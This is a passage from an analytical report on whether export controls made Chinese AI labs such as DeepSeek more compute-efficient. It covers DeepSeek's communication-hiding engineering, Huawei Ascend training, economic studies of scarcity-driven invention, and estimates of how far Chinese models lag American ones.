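An and colleagues put overall performance at about 80 percent of the standard design's for half the price, or 1.6 times the performance for the money. But they had to write their own software to reach that performance. During training, chips regularly add up their gradients, and Nvidia's communication library did this slowly on High-Flyer's servers, at 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second between machines. High-Flyer's replacement moved the gradients to each server's main processor and added them there, at 6.3 to 8.1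 gigabytes per second, while the AI chips continued computing. With this replacement, an image-recognition model trained in half the time it took with the standard software.

High-Flyer was already overlapping communication with computation on hardware it had bought more than a year before the H800 existed. It accepted slow links between chips to save money, when it could legally buy Nvidia's best servers. An and colleagues, writing in 2024, had reason to present the cluster as a success, but the hardware itself shows what the company chose in 2021. Many of the same engineers, including Zhao, later worked on V3.

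DeepSeek also designed V3's network to save money. It connected the chips through eight parallel networks, which it estimated would cost $4,390 per chip, compared with $7,500 for the usual three-layer design. A plain two-layer network costs the same $4,390 per chip but can connect only 2,048 chips. The parallel design saves money only in a larger cluster than the one DeepSeek built, so the company had evidently planned for more chips than it could get.

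### The same problem elsewhere

Labs without chip restrictions had been working for years to reduce idle time and work around slow transfers. Researchers at Microsoft and American universities introduced the standard assembly-line schedule in 2018. In 2021, Chimera, from ETH Zurich, fed batches in from both ends of the line. ZeroBubble, from a company lab in Singapore, split the backward pass in two, an idea DeepSeek adopted for DualPipe. DeepSeek compares DualPipe with all three schedules. Microsoft's Tutel, released in 2022, had already let experts compute on one part of a batch while the network carried another. Nvidia's own communication library also runs on the processors that do arithmetic, so setting aside part of the chip for communication was not a large departure either.

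DeepSeek probably went further than most labs in combining these ideas and hand-tuning the code. It is hard to tell how much further because the leading American labs disclose so little about their training software.

Those labs can also buy faster links, which DeepSeek could not. Nvidia's GB200 system connects 72 Blackwell chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculated how this would affect the speed of generating text with V3. Over InfiniBand, one exchange of tokens with the experts takes 121 microseconds, which caps output at 67 tokens per second for each user. On the GB200, it would take 6.7 microseconds, and the cap would be about 1,200. These theoretical limits ignore most of the computation, but the gap is large enough that a lab able to buy such systems might spend less effort on hiding transfers.

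### When can computation hide communication?

With V4, DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit, reorganized how it divided the work among chips, and wrote a new communication program, or kernel. Usually, a chip sends all the tokens, then computes, then returns all the results. The new kernel overlaps these steps by dividing the experts into small groups, or waves. It starts computing on a wave as soon as that wave's tokens arrive, while the next wave's tokens and the previous wave's results are still in transit. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, general inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as with good software that kept the steps separate. Some tasks that need quick responses, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, ran up to 1.96 times as fast.

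DeepSeek credits ByteDance's Comet and a 2025 Cornell University project with inspiring the method. It published the Nvidia version first. In September 2026, it added Huawei versions of its multiplication and communication software (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*).

The V4 paper also gives a condition for hiding communication completely. Each expert consists of three tables with h × d parameters, where h is the length of a token's list of numbers and d is the expert's internal width. Every parameter takes two operations, so one token costs an expert 6hd operations. The same token requires h bytes on the way out and 2h on the way back. Computation takes at least as long as communication if

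compute speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

V4-Pro's experts have a width d of 3,072, which gives a limit of 6,144 operations per byte. V3's narrower experts had a d of 2,048 and a limit of 4,096. Wider experts do more computation on each token, so they can tolerate slower links.

The table applies V4-Pro's limit to Nvidia's chips at their rated 8-bit speeds. It assumes that every link runs at the full one-way speed given above.

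| Chip and link | Compute (trillion operations per second) | Link (gigabytes per second) | Operations per byte | Within 6,144? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 1,979 | 450 | 4,398 | Yes |
| H800, NVLink | 1,979 | 200 | 9,895 | No |
| H100 or H800, InfiniBand | 1,979 | 50 | 39,580 | No |
| H20, NVLink | 296 | 450 | 658 | Yes |
| H20, InfiniBand | 296 | 50 | 5,920 | Barely |

Inside a server, the H800 would meet the condition if its NVLink had not been reduced. However, chips rarely reach their rated speed. An H800 could run at up to 62 percent of its 8-bit rating before NVLink held it back, and V3's training averaged about 22 percent. Between servers, the H100 and H800 miss the condition by the same wide margin. The formula assumes a separate transfer for every expert, so sending each token only once per server helps both chips.

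The H20 does arithmetic so slowly that even InfiniBand can keep up with it. The pressure to use links sparingly therefore came mostly from H800s that labs had bought before October 2023. In the V4 paper, DeepSeek advises chipmakers to stop adding link speed once a chip meets the condition.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips posed a harder problem because they had less mature software as well as slower hardware. The best-documented training run on these chips is Huawei's own. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model scored about as well as DeepSeek's R1 on a range of tests.

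The team measured utilization, the share of a chip's rated arithmetic speed that goes into useful work. Utilization rose from 18.9 percent in the first setup to 30.0 percent in the final one, a relative improvement of 58.7 percent. Speeding up the ordinary processors that issue instructions to the Ascend chips contributed the most, 20.6 points of that improvement. Better use of memory contributed 15.8 points, overlapping communication with computation 12.8, and merging small operations into larger ones 9.5. The overlap eventually hid 95 percent of the communication, but slow links were only one of several problems, and not the biggest.

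Huawei's engineers knew DeepSeek's methods but did not adopt its DualPipe schedule, because it doubles the memory needed for parameters. Their own schedule left chips idle 10.5 percent of the time, about the same as V3's. They reorganized the traffic so that more of it stayed inside servers, as DeepSeek did. They also used tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek did not use, across eight chips.

They also used simulations to compare about 10,000 model designs and find one that would suit the Ascend. The best design had 61 layers, 256 experts per layer, eight chosen experts and one shared expert, like V3. It differed mainly in using longer lists of numbers for each token (7,680 instead of 7,168), because Ascend chips do arithmetic quickly relative to the speed of their links and memory. The resemblance is not surprising, since the search covered only models built from DeepSeek-style parts, but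 V3's proportions evidently work on chips other than the H800.

Huawei later refined these techniques for a smaller model. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35 percent relative increase in utilization.

After R1 came out, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. When DeepSeek tried to train on them, it ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of Huawei's software, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of that report. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) and SemiAnalysis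 linked the failed attempt to the new model's delay.

By 2026, some training on Ascend was working. James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) reports the Shenzhen government's announcement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the model, a much smaller job than the main training run. Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) adds that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper's report that DeepSeek would try again to train a model on Ascend. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the newer Ascend 950 as the main chip for that run.

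### Lost speed and how much of it came back

Export controls influenced the work on Ascend more clearly than any other engineering in this debate. A lab that could freely buy Nvidia's chips would have had little reason to put up with failed runs and unfinished software, although Huawei would have wanted customers even without the controls, and Beijing pushed labs toward its chips. Shan and Patel describe the partnership between Huawei and DeepSeek as an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading lab to show that its chips work and DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", gets hardware.

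This work reduced Huawei's disadvantage but did not eliminate it. V3's utilization on H800s was 39 or 44 percent, depending on how one counts the arithmetic in attention, while Huawei reached 30 percent after all its improvements. The gap in output was wider. Pangu Ultra MoE trained on about 240 tokens per second per chip and V3 on about 1,540, although the two models have nearly the same number of active parameters. Different training text lengths may explain some of that gap, and the H800 also benefited from 8-bit arithmetic.

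DeepSeek's work on the H800 recovered much more. V3's training run reached 39 to 44 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed, which is about what labs normally get from an H100, although this somewhat overstates V3's efficiency because the run was mostly 8-bit. With enough effort, the engineers made the restricted chip perform roughly like the unrestricted one. H100 owners can also run some of their software, such as DualPipe or V4's kernel, to waste less time on transfers.

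None of this engineering reduces the number of operations that training requires. Hiding communication reduced the chip-hours needed to train V3, but it can't explain why V3 needed less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1.

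## Labs with more and less compute compared

If scarcity makes labs more efficient, the labs with the least compute should develop the most efficient methods. For almost a century, economists have studied how shortages of other inputs, such as labor and cotton, affect invention. They have found that a shortage can change what people invent without making them invent more.

### When a shortage encourages invention

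In 1932 the British economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", because people look for ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. The historian H. J. Habakkuk later used this idea to explain why American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century. American workers were scarce and expensive, so machines that replaced them were worth more.

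Acemoglu (2010) points out in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that scarcity can also discourage invention. An industry with fewer workers has fewer people to use a new machine, and firms that pay higher wages have less profit to spend on one. Acemoglu shows that the outcome depends on how new technology changes the value of an additional worker. A labor shortage encourages innovation if the technology makes that worker less valuable, but slows it if the technology makes that worker more valuable, as most standard models of economic growth assume.

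The same reasoning can apply to chips. Let C be a lab's compute and A the efficiency of its methods, so that its effective compute is A × C. If a model's value grows in proportion to A × C, doubling A doubles what one more chip is worth, and a shortage of chips makes better methods less rewarding. If each doubling of A × C adds the same amount of value, better methods don't change what one more chip is worth, and a shortage doesn't change how rewarding they are. Scarcity encourages better methods only if returns diminish faster than in this second case. Nobody has measured AI labs' returns well enough to know which case applies. But Amodei has remarked that companies put their efficiency gains back into training smarter models, which suggests that better methods make labs want more chips.

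Scarcity can also affect which inputs inventors work on. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two opposing forces. The high price of a scarce input encourages inventions that make better use of it, while the large market for a plentiful input encourages inventions that use the plentiful one. The second force is stronger when one input can easily replace the other.

### Cotton in the American Civil War

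Hanlon (2014; published in *Econometrica* in 2015) used a real shortage to test these ideas in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*. In 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. During the Civil War, the Union navy blockaded southern ports, and British cotton production fell by as much as half. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to use because its small seeds clung to the fibers, it contained more dirt, and American gins (the machines that remove the seeds) cut its fibers to pieces.

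Hanlon collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 and sorted them into 22 kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three kinds dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening compressed cotton, and devices for removing dirt while combing the fibers. The other 19 served as a comparison, since anything that encouraged patenting in general should have affected them too.

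Before the war, the three kinds accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war and fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to the other 19 kinds. Patents that inventors paid to renew also increased, although that result is statistically weaker. One machine maker, Dobson & Barlow, made no gins before the war, then produced four designs in about four years. Hanlon roughly estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 16 to 18 percent a few years later.

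Indian cotton became much more plentiful relative to American cotton, and at first its relative price fell, as one would expect. From late 1862 it recovered to its prewar level and stayed there, because the new machines let mills make better use of Indian cotton. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively plentiful, but inventors largely ignored them because the supplies were small, and their relative prices stayed low.

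Inventors therefore concentrated on the cotton that mills could get rather than on ways to use less of the scarce American cotton. Patenting did not increase for other kinds of spinning machinery, for weaving, or outside textiles. Chinese labs' engineering for H800s and Huawei's Ascend chips fits this pattern well because it made second-best hardware more useful. Mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training fit it less well because they help just as much on the best chips.

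Hanlon also found that simple improvements appeared in the first year of the war, so the 19 months between the first chip controls and DeepSeek-V2 were long enough for a shortage to influence research. But the study compared kinds of machinery, not companies, so it does not show that the firms with the least cotton invented the most, which the argument about Chinese labs requires.

### Hyper-connections and Muon

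Two recent training methods passed between labs with very different amounts of compute. The first, hyper-connections, came from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has far more compute than DeepSeek.

In an ordinary language model, layers pass information forward only through a single list of numbers for each token, to which each layer adds its output. In September 2024, ByteDance researchers proposed keeping several lists, typically four, and letting the model learn how to mix them between layers. In a test, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters reached the same loss about 1.8 times as fast with this method.

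DeepSeek found that the method became unstable in larger models. Each layer multiplies the lists by a small table of mixing weights, and dozens of these multiplications can make the numbers grow out of control. In a DeepSeek model with 27 billion parameters, the mixing amplified some signals about 3,000 times. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek published a solution that allows only tables with no negative weights in which every row and column adds up to one. Such a table can move information between the lists but can't increase the total. With optimized software, the four lists added 6.7 percent to training time. DeepSeek used the method in V4.

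A lab with plenty of compute by Chinese standards had the original idea, and a lab with less made it work at scale. Both faced the same export controls, so the controls alone cannot explain the difference between them.

The second method, Muon, is an optimizer, the part of the training software that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters as a unit and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Keller Jordan and other researchers in the United States developed Muon in late 2024 during an open contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Muon made the contest's fastest run about 35 percent faster.

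In February 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon also worked on much larger models after two changes. The company added a mechanism that keeps parameters from growing too large and adjusted the updates so that tables of parameters with different shapes changed at a similar rate. In its tests, Muon needed about 52 percent as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Moonshot then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

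Muon is good evidence that people can discover an efficient training method with very little compute. But its inventors, though on a small budget, worked in a country without chip restrictions and used the best chips then in wide use. If the export controls mattered here, they made Moonshot more willing to try the method on a large model, which would support the redirection claim but not the claim that scarcity led to invention.

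The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is another lab with a small budget and no export restrictions. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the American research group Epoch AI, reports that Ai2's Olmo 3 model beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, which was only one part of Ai2's training method. Ai2 saved mainly on data. Olmo 3 is a dense model, so a shortage of compute did not lead Ai2 to mixture-of-experts, the method that saved DeepSeek the most.

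### The cost of finding out what works

Epoch AI's article compares the leading labs with labs that have roughly a tenth as much compute. It concludes that the smaller labs have no general advantage in discovering new methods and that the larger ones probably do, mainly because research itself takes compute. A lab has to test an idea on models of several sizes to learn whether it will still help in a full-sized one, and most ideas fail.

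Two Chinese startups, Zhipu and MiniMax, disclosed how much they spend on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the FLOP its released models required, a range of plausible chip utilization, and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

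| | OpenAI | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Research and development compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Remainder | $4.5 billion | $189 million | $109 million |

OpenAI therefore had about 24 times as much to spend on experiments and related work as Zhipu, and 41 times as much as MiniMax. A lab that could copy what worked elsewhere would need few experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but much of its figure comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without its video models, its share drops to about 12 percent. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they show only that the smaller labs,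 like OpenAI, spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

Epoch AI also points out that Google and OpenAI had a lot of compute and still developed modern language models, the laws that predict how these models improve with scale, and reasoning models. It accepts that such ideas may have been possible with less compute. These three famous successes are not a representative sample, and the inventors did not always need much compute. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, and Google trained the larger of its original versions in three and a half days on eight chips.

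Smaller labs benefit from copying larger ones. After DeepMind announced its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, before DeepMind published the details. The team used perhaps half as much compute, but its system scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Large labs can copy small ones just as easily, especially when the small ones publish their work.

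### Methods that pay off at scale

If new methods save more compute in larger training runs, small labs face a further disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so multiplying the savings from DeepSeek's various methods may also give too high a total.

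Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. Most of the improvements helped about equally at every size, but the advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they moved to a lower target loss. By extrapolation, it reaches 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. The other change that depended on scale was a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022. It adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the researchers compared them by their logarithms:

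log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

On this measure, the two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, both rich in compute, made both changes. Such changes also look modest at small scale, so a lab that can run only small experiments may overlook them.

But the models in these experiments had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The largest was smaller than a single expert in one layer of DeepSeek-V3. The 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating a trend over several orders of magnitude, and better tuning of the LSTMs could reduce it.

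Even if the extrapolation is right, it has little bearing on the difference between DeepSeek and OpenAI. V3's training run used about 250 times the 2023 figure, which is enough for DeepSeek to get the full benefit of both changes, and both have been public for years. The finding is more relevant to a university group than to a company with thousands of H800s. It does weaken the general idea that a small compute budget helps researchers discover efficient methods.

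### Are small labs bolder?

Epoch AI acknowledges a reasonable counterargument. A failed training run costs a large lab many times more money than it costs a small one, so large labs may stick to proven methods while small ones take risks on ideas that could save a lot of compute. Meta's caution with Llama 3.1, a dense model trained in 16 bits, fits this argument.

A failure does more harm to a lab when it uses up a larger share of the lab's compute. Final training runs took a larger share of research spending at MiniMax than at OpenAI, so MiniMax has less left over if one goes wrong. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips reportedly delayed its next model by months. A lab with 20 times as much compute could have made the attempt alongside its main work.

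The argument is stronger for early research. In a 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that free exploration needs very few chips and mainly requires ideas, according to a translation by the newsletter The Low Down. The Muon optimizer and Liang's account of how a junior researcher thought of multi-head latent attention both support this. But if exploration needs few chips, large labs can do it too. A shortage of compute then neither helps nor hurts at that stage, and it becomes a handicap when a lab has to test an idea at scale.

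### What Liang and Tang say about compute

In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang complained about the chip bans and estimated that China's best labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to model structure and training methods, and the other to less efficient use of data.

Twenty-one months after the export controls began, Liang, the head of China's most efficient lab, thought that Chinese labs in general were well behind on efficiency. His estimate suggests that the leading foreign labs had until then done more to save compute, even though they had more chips. This is some evidence against the claim that scarcity makes labs more efficient. Scarcity may still have given Chinese labs a reason to catch up, and Liang said DeepSeek was trying to close the gap.

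Liang's later comments come from a less certain source. In July 2026, minutes of a meeting with investors, apparently held on May 20, began to circulate online. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, published in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the content. DeepSeek had not responded to their questions. The business site Huxiu published a full text, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), and warned that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, that AI had edited it, and that names and numbers might be wrong. Liang was also raising money at the time, and had reason to tell investors that resources were what DeepSeek lacked.

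According to the minutes, Liang attributed every visible difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, to computing power. DeepSeek chose its model sizes based on what its chips allowed and was nowhere near the point where larger models would stop helping. This supports the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency. Liang said that with limited compute, more efficient methods let DeepSeek train a larger model, and that big companies would not necessarily see it that way. In The Low Down's translation, Liang also said that American labs had not learned to cut costs because they did not have to.

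But Liang also gave a reason unrelated to chips, which is that DeepSeek's employees want ordinary people to be able to afford its models. 李 and 温 quote Liang as calling low cost part of the company's vision, and in the 虎嗅网 text Liang recalls that staff cheered when the company cut the price of one model to a quarter. Liang added that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times higher than DeepSeek's, though this was a guess. If Liang was right, the export controls cannot be the whole explanation, because all three companies were subject to them. Alibaba and Tencent may have economized less because they had more chips, or DeepSeek may have had better engineers.

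The minutes also make it harder to say how scarce DeepSeek's compute was. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips in May 2026, most of them delivered in the previous two months. In 2025, CSIS relayed an industry estimate of 50,000 chips, but 30,000 of those were H20s, and all 50,000 together would equal about 24,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic speed. The two totals are close, but if most of the chips arrived only in spring 2026, DeepSeek had far less compute in 2025 than the estimate implied.

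ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly told investors that those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips". A company's size therefore doesn't reliably show how tightly export controls constrain it.

Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". The remark concerns the quality of the models, so Zhipu could still be using its chips very efficiently. But it suggests that efficient methods had not made up for the lack of compute.

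### Money, prices and people

Chinese labs are short of compute partly because they have less money, not only because chips are scarce. MiniMax and Zhipu together spent about $357 million on research compute in roughly a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax rents all of its research compute. With larger budgets, both labs could have rented more, even if the best chips were unavailable in China.

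Liang's position on money also seems to have changed. In 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem. By the time of the investor meeting, the company had raised or was about to raise more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and he said that spending all of it on compute would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He estimated that training alone would require 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s. Export controls make each unit of compute more expensive for a Chinese lab, so the effects of limited money and limited chips are hard to separate. But OpenAI's much larger budget would have created a large gap even without the controls.

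Price competition gives Chinese labs another reason to cut costs, though it probably matters more to DeepSeek's rivals than to DeepSeek. Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and that lowering them further would hardly change demand. Greater efficiency would therefore bring DeepSeek more profit or free up chips for research, but attract few new customers. Labs that have to match DeepSeek's prices at several times its costs are under more pressure, but they have not obviously produced more efficient methods.

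Talent is an unlikely explanation for a general Chinese lead in efficiency, because the richest labs should be able to hire the best researchers and so develop the best methods. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the American labs still pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions also stay there.

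DeepSeek's hiring and research culture may explain why it does better than other Chinese labs. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that everyone on the V2 team had come from within China, most of them recent graduates or doctoral students. According to ChinaTalk, assigned projects take up no more than half of DeepSeek researchers' time, and they can spend the rest on their own ideas as long as compute is available. This freedom could easily produce unusual methods, but it requires spare chips, so compute scarcity is unlikely to have caused it.

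### What the published record leaves out

Many of the publicly known efficient methods are Chinese partly because Chinese labs publish theirs. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that it helped attract researchers. If a leading American lab had been using something like hyper-connections since 2023, outsiders would probably not know. OpenAI hired Keller Jordan soon after Muon appeared, but has not said whether it uses the optimizer in its main models. A list of published methods therefore overstates the Chinese contribution by an unknown amount.

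Comparing Chinese labs with one another avoids much of this problem, because many of them publish their methods. There is no simple relationship between those methods and how much compute each lab has. ByteDance, which has among the most compute, developed hyper-connections and the communication software that inspired part of DeepSeek's V4. MiniMax, which has among the least, temporarily returned to a form of attention that needs more memory. Moonshot and DeepSeek were quick to use the Muon optimizer on large models, as the scarcity argument would predict, but two labs adopting one optimizer is weak evidence of a pattern.

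DeepSeek has so far shown no sign of becoming less interested in using chips efficiently as it gets more of them. If the minutes are right, its compute more than doubled in the spring of 2026. In September it released V4.1-Flash, whose cache takes up 890 bytes per token, the smallest of any model it had built. This is only a rough test, because its engineers may have settled on the design before the chips arrived, and DeepSeek still had much less compute than the leading American labs.

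## How much more Chinese labs get from each unit of compute

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and the belief that Chinese labs are far more efficient than American ones rests largely on that figure. The figure covers one training run, but people often compare it with the budgets of whole companies.

### What the V3 figure includes

DeepSeek added up the chip-hours for V3's official training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

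2,788,000 H800-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Nearly all of those hours went into the main run, and most of the rest went into extending the length of text the model can handle. DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3 in post-training.

The omitted research probably cost several times as much as V3's final training run. At OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, final training runs took between 10 and 23 percent of research compute. If V3's share was similar, the compute for the whole project cost roughly $24 million to $56 million.

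Amodei drew the same distinction in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had would have cost about $1 billion, so he thought the company's total spending was not very different from that of American labs. The American labs' individual training runs also cost far less than the billions that people were comparing with V3's cost. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which remained better than V3 at some important tasks, including real-world coding.

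### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had done, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for export controls. But he used numbers that others can check, at least roughly.

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was not quite as good, and Amodei allowed another factor of two for that. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

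If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $40 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost roughly four to seven times as much to train as V3, slightly less than Amodei's factor of eight. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^24 for V3, a ratio of almost exactly eight, though it labels the Sonnet figure speculative.

The weakest step is the factor of two for quality. On Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.5 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0. The update had three more months of work behind it, so this doesn't settle how good the first V3 was. But if V3 needs no allowance for lower quality, and the ratio of eight is right, it cost about half as much to train as the trend predicted. That would be a good result, but a much smaller gain than the headlines suggested.

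### The claim of four to seven times

After touring 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter *Exponential View* estimated in May 2026 that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's quality to the compute used to train it. The estimate appears in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026).

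Azhar and Petrovic start with national totals. The United States had about three times China's AI computing capacity in 2023 and nearly eight times by the beginning of 2026. At the end of 2025, China had roughly the capacity the United States had two years earlier. But hundreds of millions of people in China were using AI by then, while American capacity in 2023 had gone mostly into training. Azhar and Petrovic assume that half of China's capacity serves users. The remaining half, available for training, matches the American level of mid-2023, so Chinese models should be at least two years behind, but the measured lag is six to eight months.

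The factor of 4 to 7 follows from those lags. If American capacity grew eightfold in two years, it doubled every eight months. The expected lag of two years is then three doublings and the actual lag of eight months is one, which leaves two doublings, or a factor of 4, to explain. If the expected lag is two and a half years, from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, the factor is 6.7. This means Chinese labs matched American models from eight months earlier with between a seventh and a quarter of the training compute that American labs had then.

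The share of compute used for inference is a weak point in the comparison. Azhar and Petrovic put Chinese usage at about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, or 300 trillion a day. The translator notes that China's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion a day in March. If Chinese companies use less of their compute to serve users, they have more left for training, and their results are less surprising. But five companies dominate training in the United States, while China's smaller total is split among many more. Each Chinese lab therefore has even less compute than the national totals suggest, which makes the results more surprising.

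### What a follower gets anyway

There is a bigger problem with the estimate, and Azhar and Petrovic state it themselves. Their expected lag assumes that training methods stay equally efficient over time. Methods improve everywhere, though, and a lab that trains its model eight months after a rival can use eight months of progress made by the whole field. With Amodei's fourfold annual trend, that progress is worth

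4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5

and dividing the original estimate by it gives

4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 and 7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8

Something specific to Chinese labs could explain the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2.8. This range is a new calculation that combines two sets of rough figures, so its decimals are not reliable.

That estimate could well be too low. Amodei's trend describes falling costs, and part of the fall comes from better chips, which should not count toward how much a lab gets from a given amount of compute. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better methods alone gave a 1.68-fold gain a year. At that rate, methods improve by a factor of only 1.4 in eight months, and removing that gain leaves a factor of about 2.8 to 5. Amodei thought the pace had risen considerably since 2020, so the true factor is probably between the two estimates. Subtracting the general trend also removes some of what Chinese labs contributed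 to it, such as multi-head latent attention, which everyone can now use.

The length of the lag matters even more, because it enters the calculation twice. A shorter lag means Chinese labs are matching more recent American models, which took more compute, and they have had less time to benefit from general progress. With a lag of three months and Amodei's trend, the unexplained factor rises to between 4.4 and 7.3. With nine months it falls to between 1.3 and 2.2, and with a full year it more or less disappears.

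### Measuring the lag

Estimates of the lag differ enough to change the answer. Epoch AI's index gives an average since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that covers only hacking skills. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives one of the lowest estimates, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the most recent.

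| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, quoted by Azhar and Petrovic | Chinese models in general | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 8 |
| Asia Society, 2026 | Best Chinese models | 2 to 3 |
| AISI, July 2026, quoted by Clark | Hacking skills of open models | 4 to 7 |
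| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | up to 9 |

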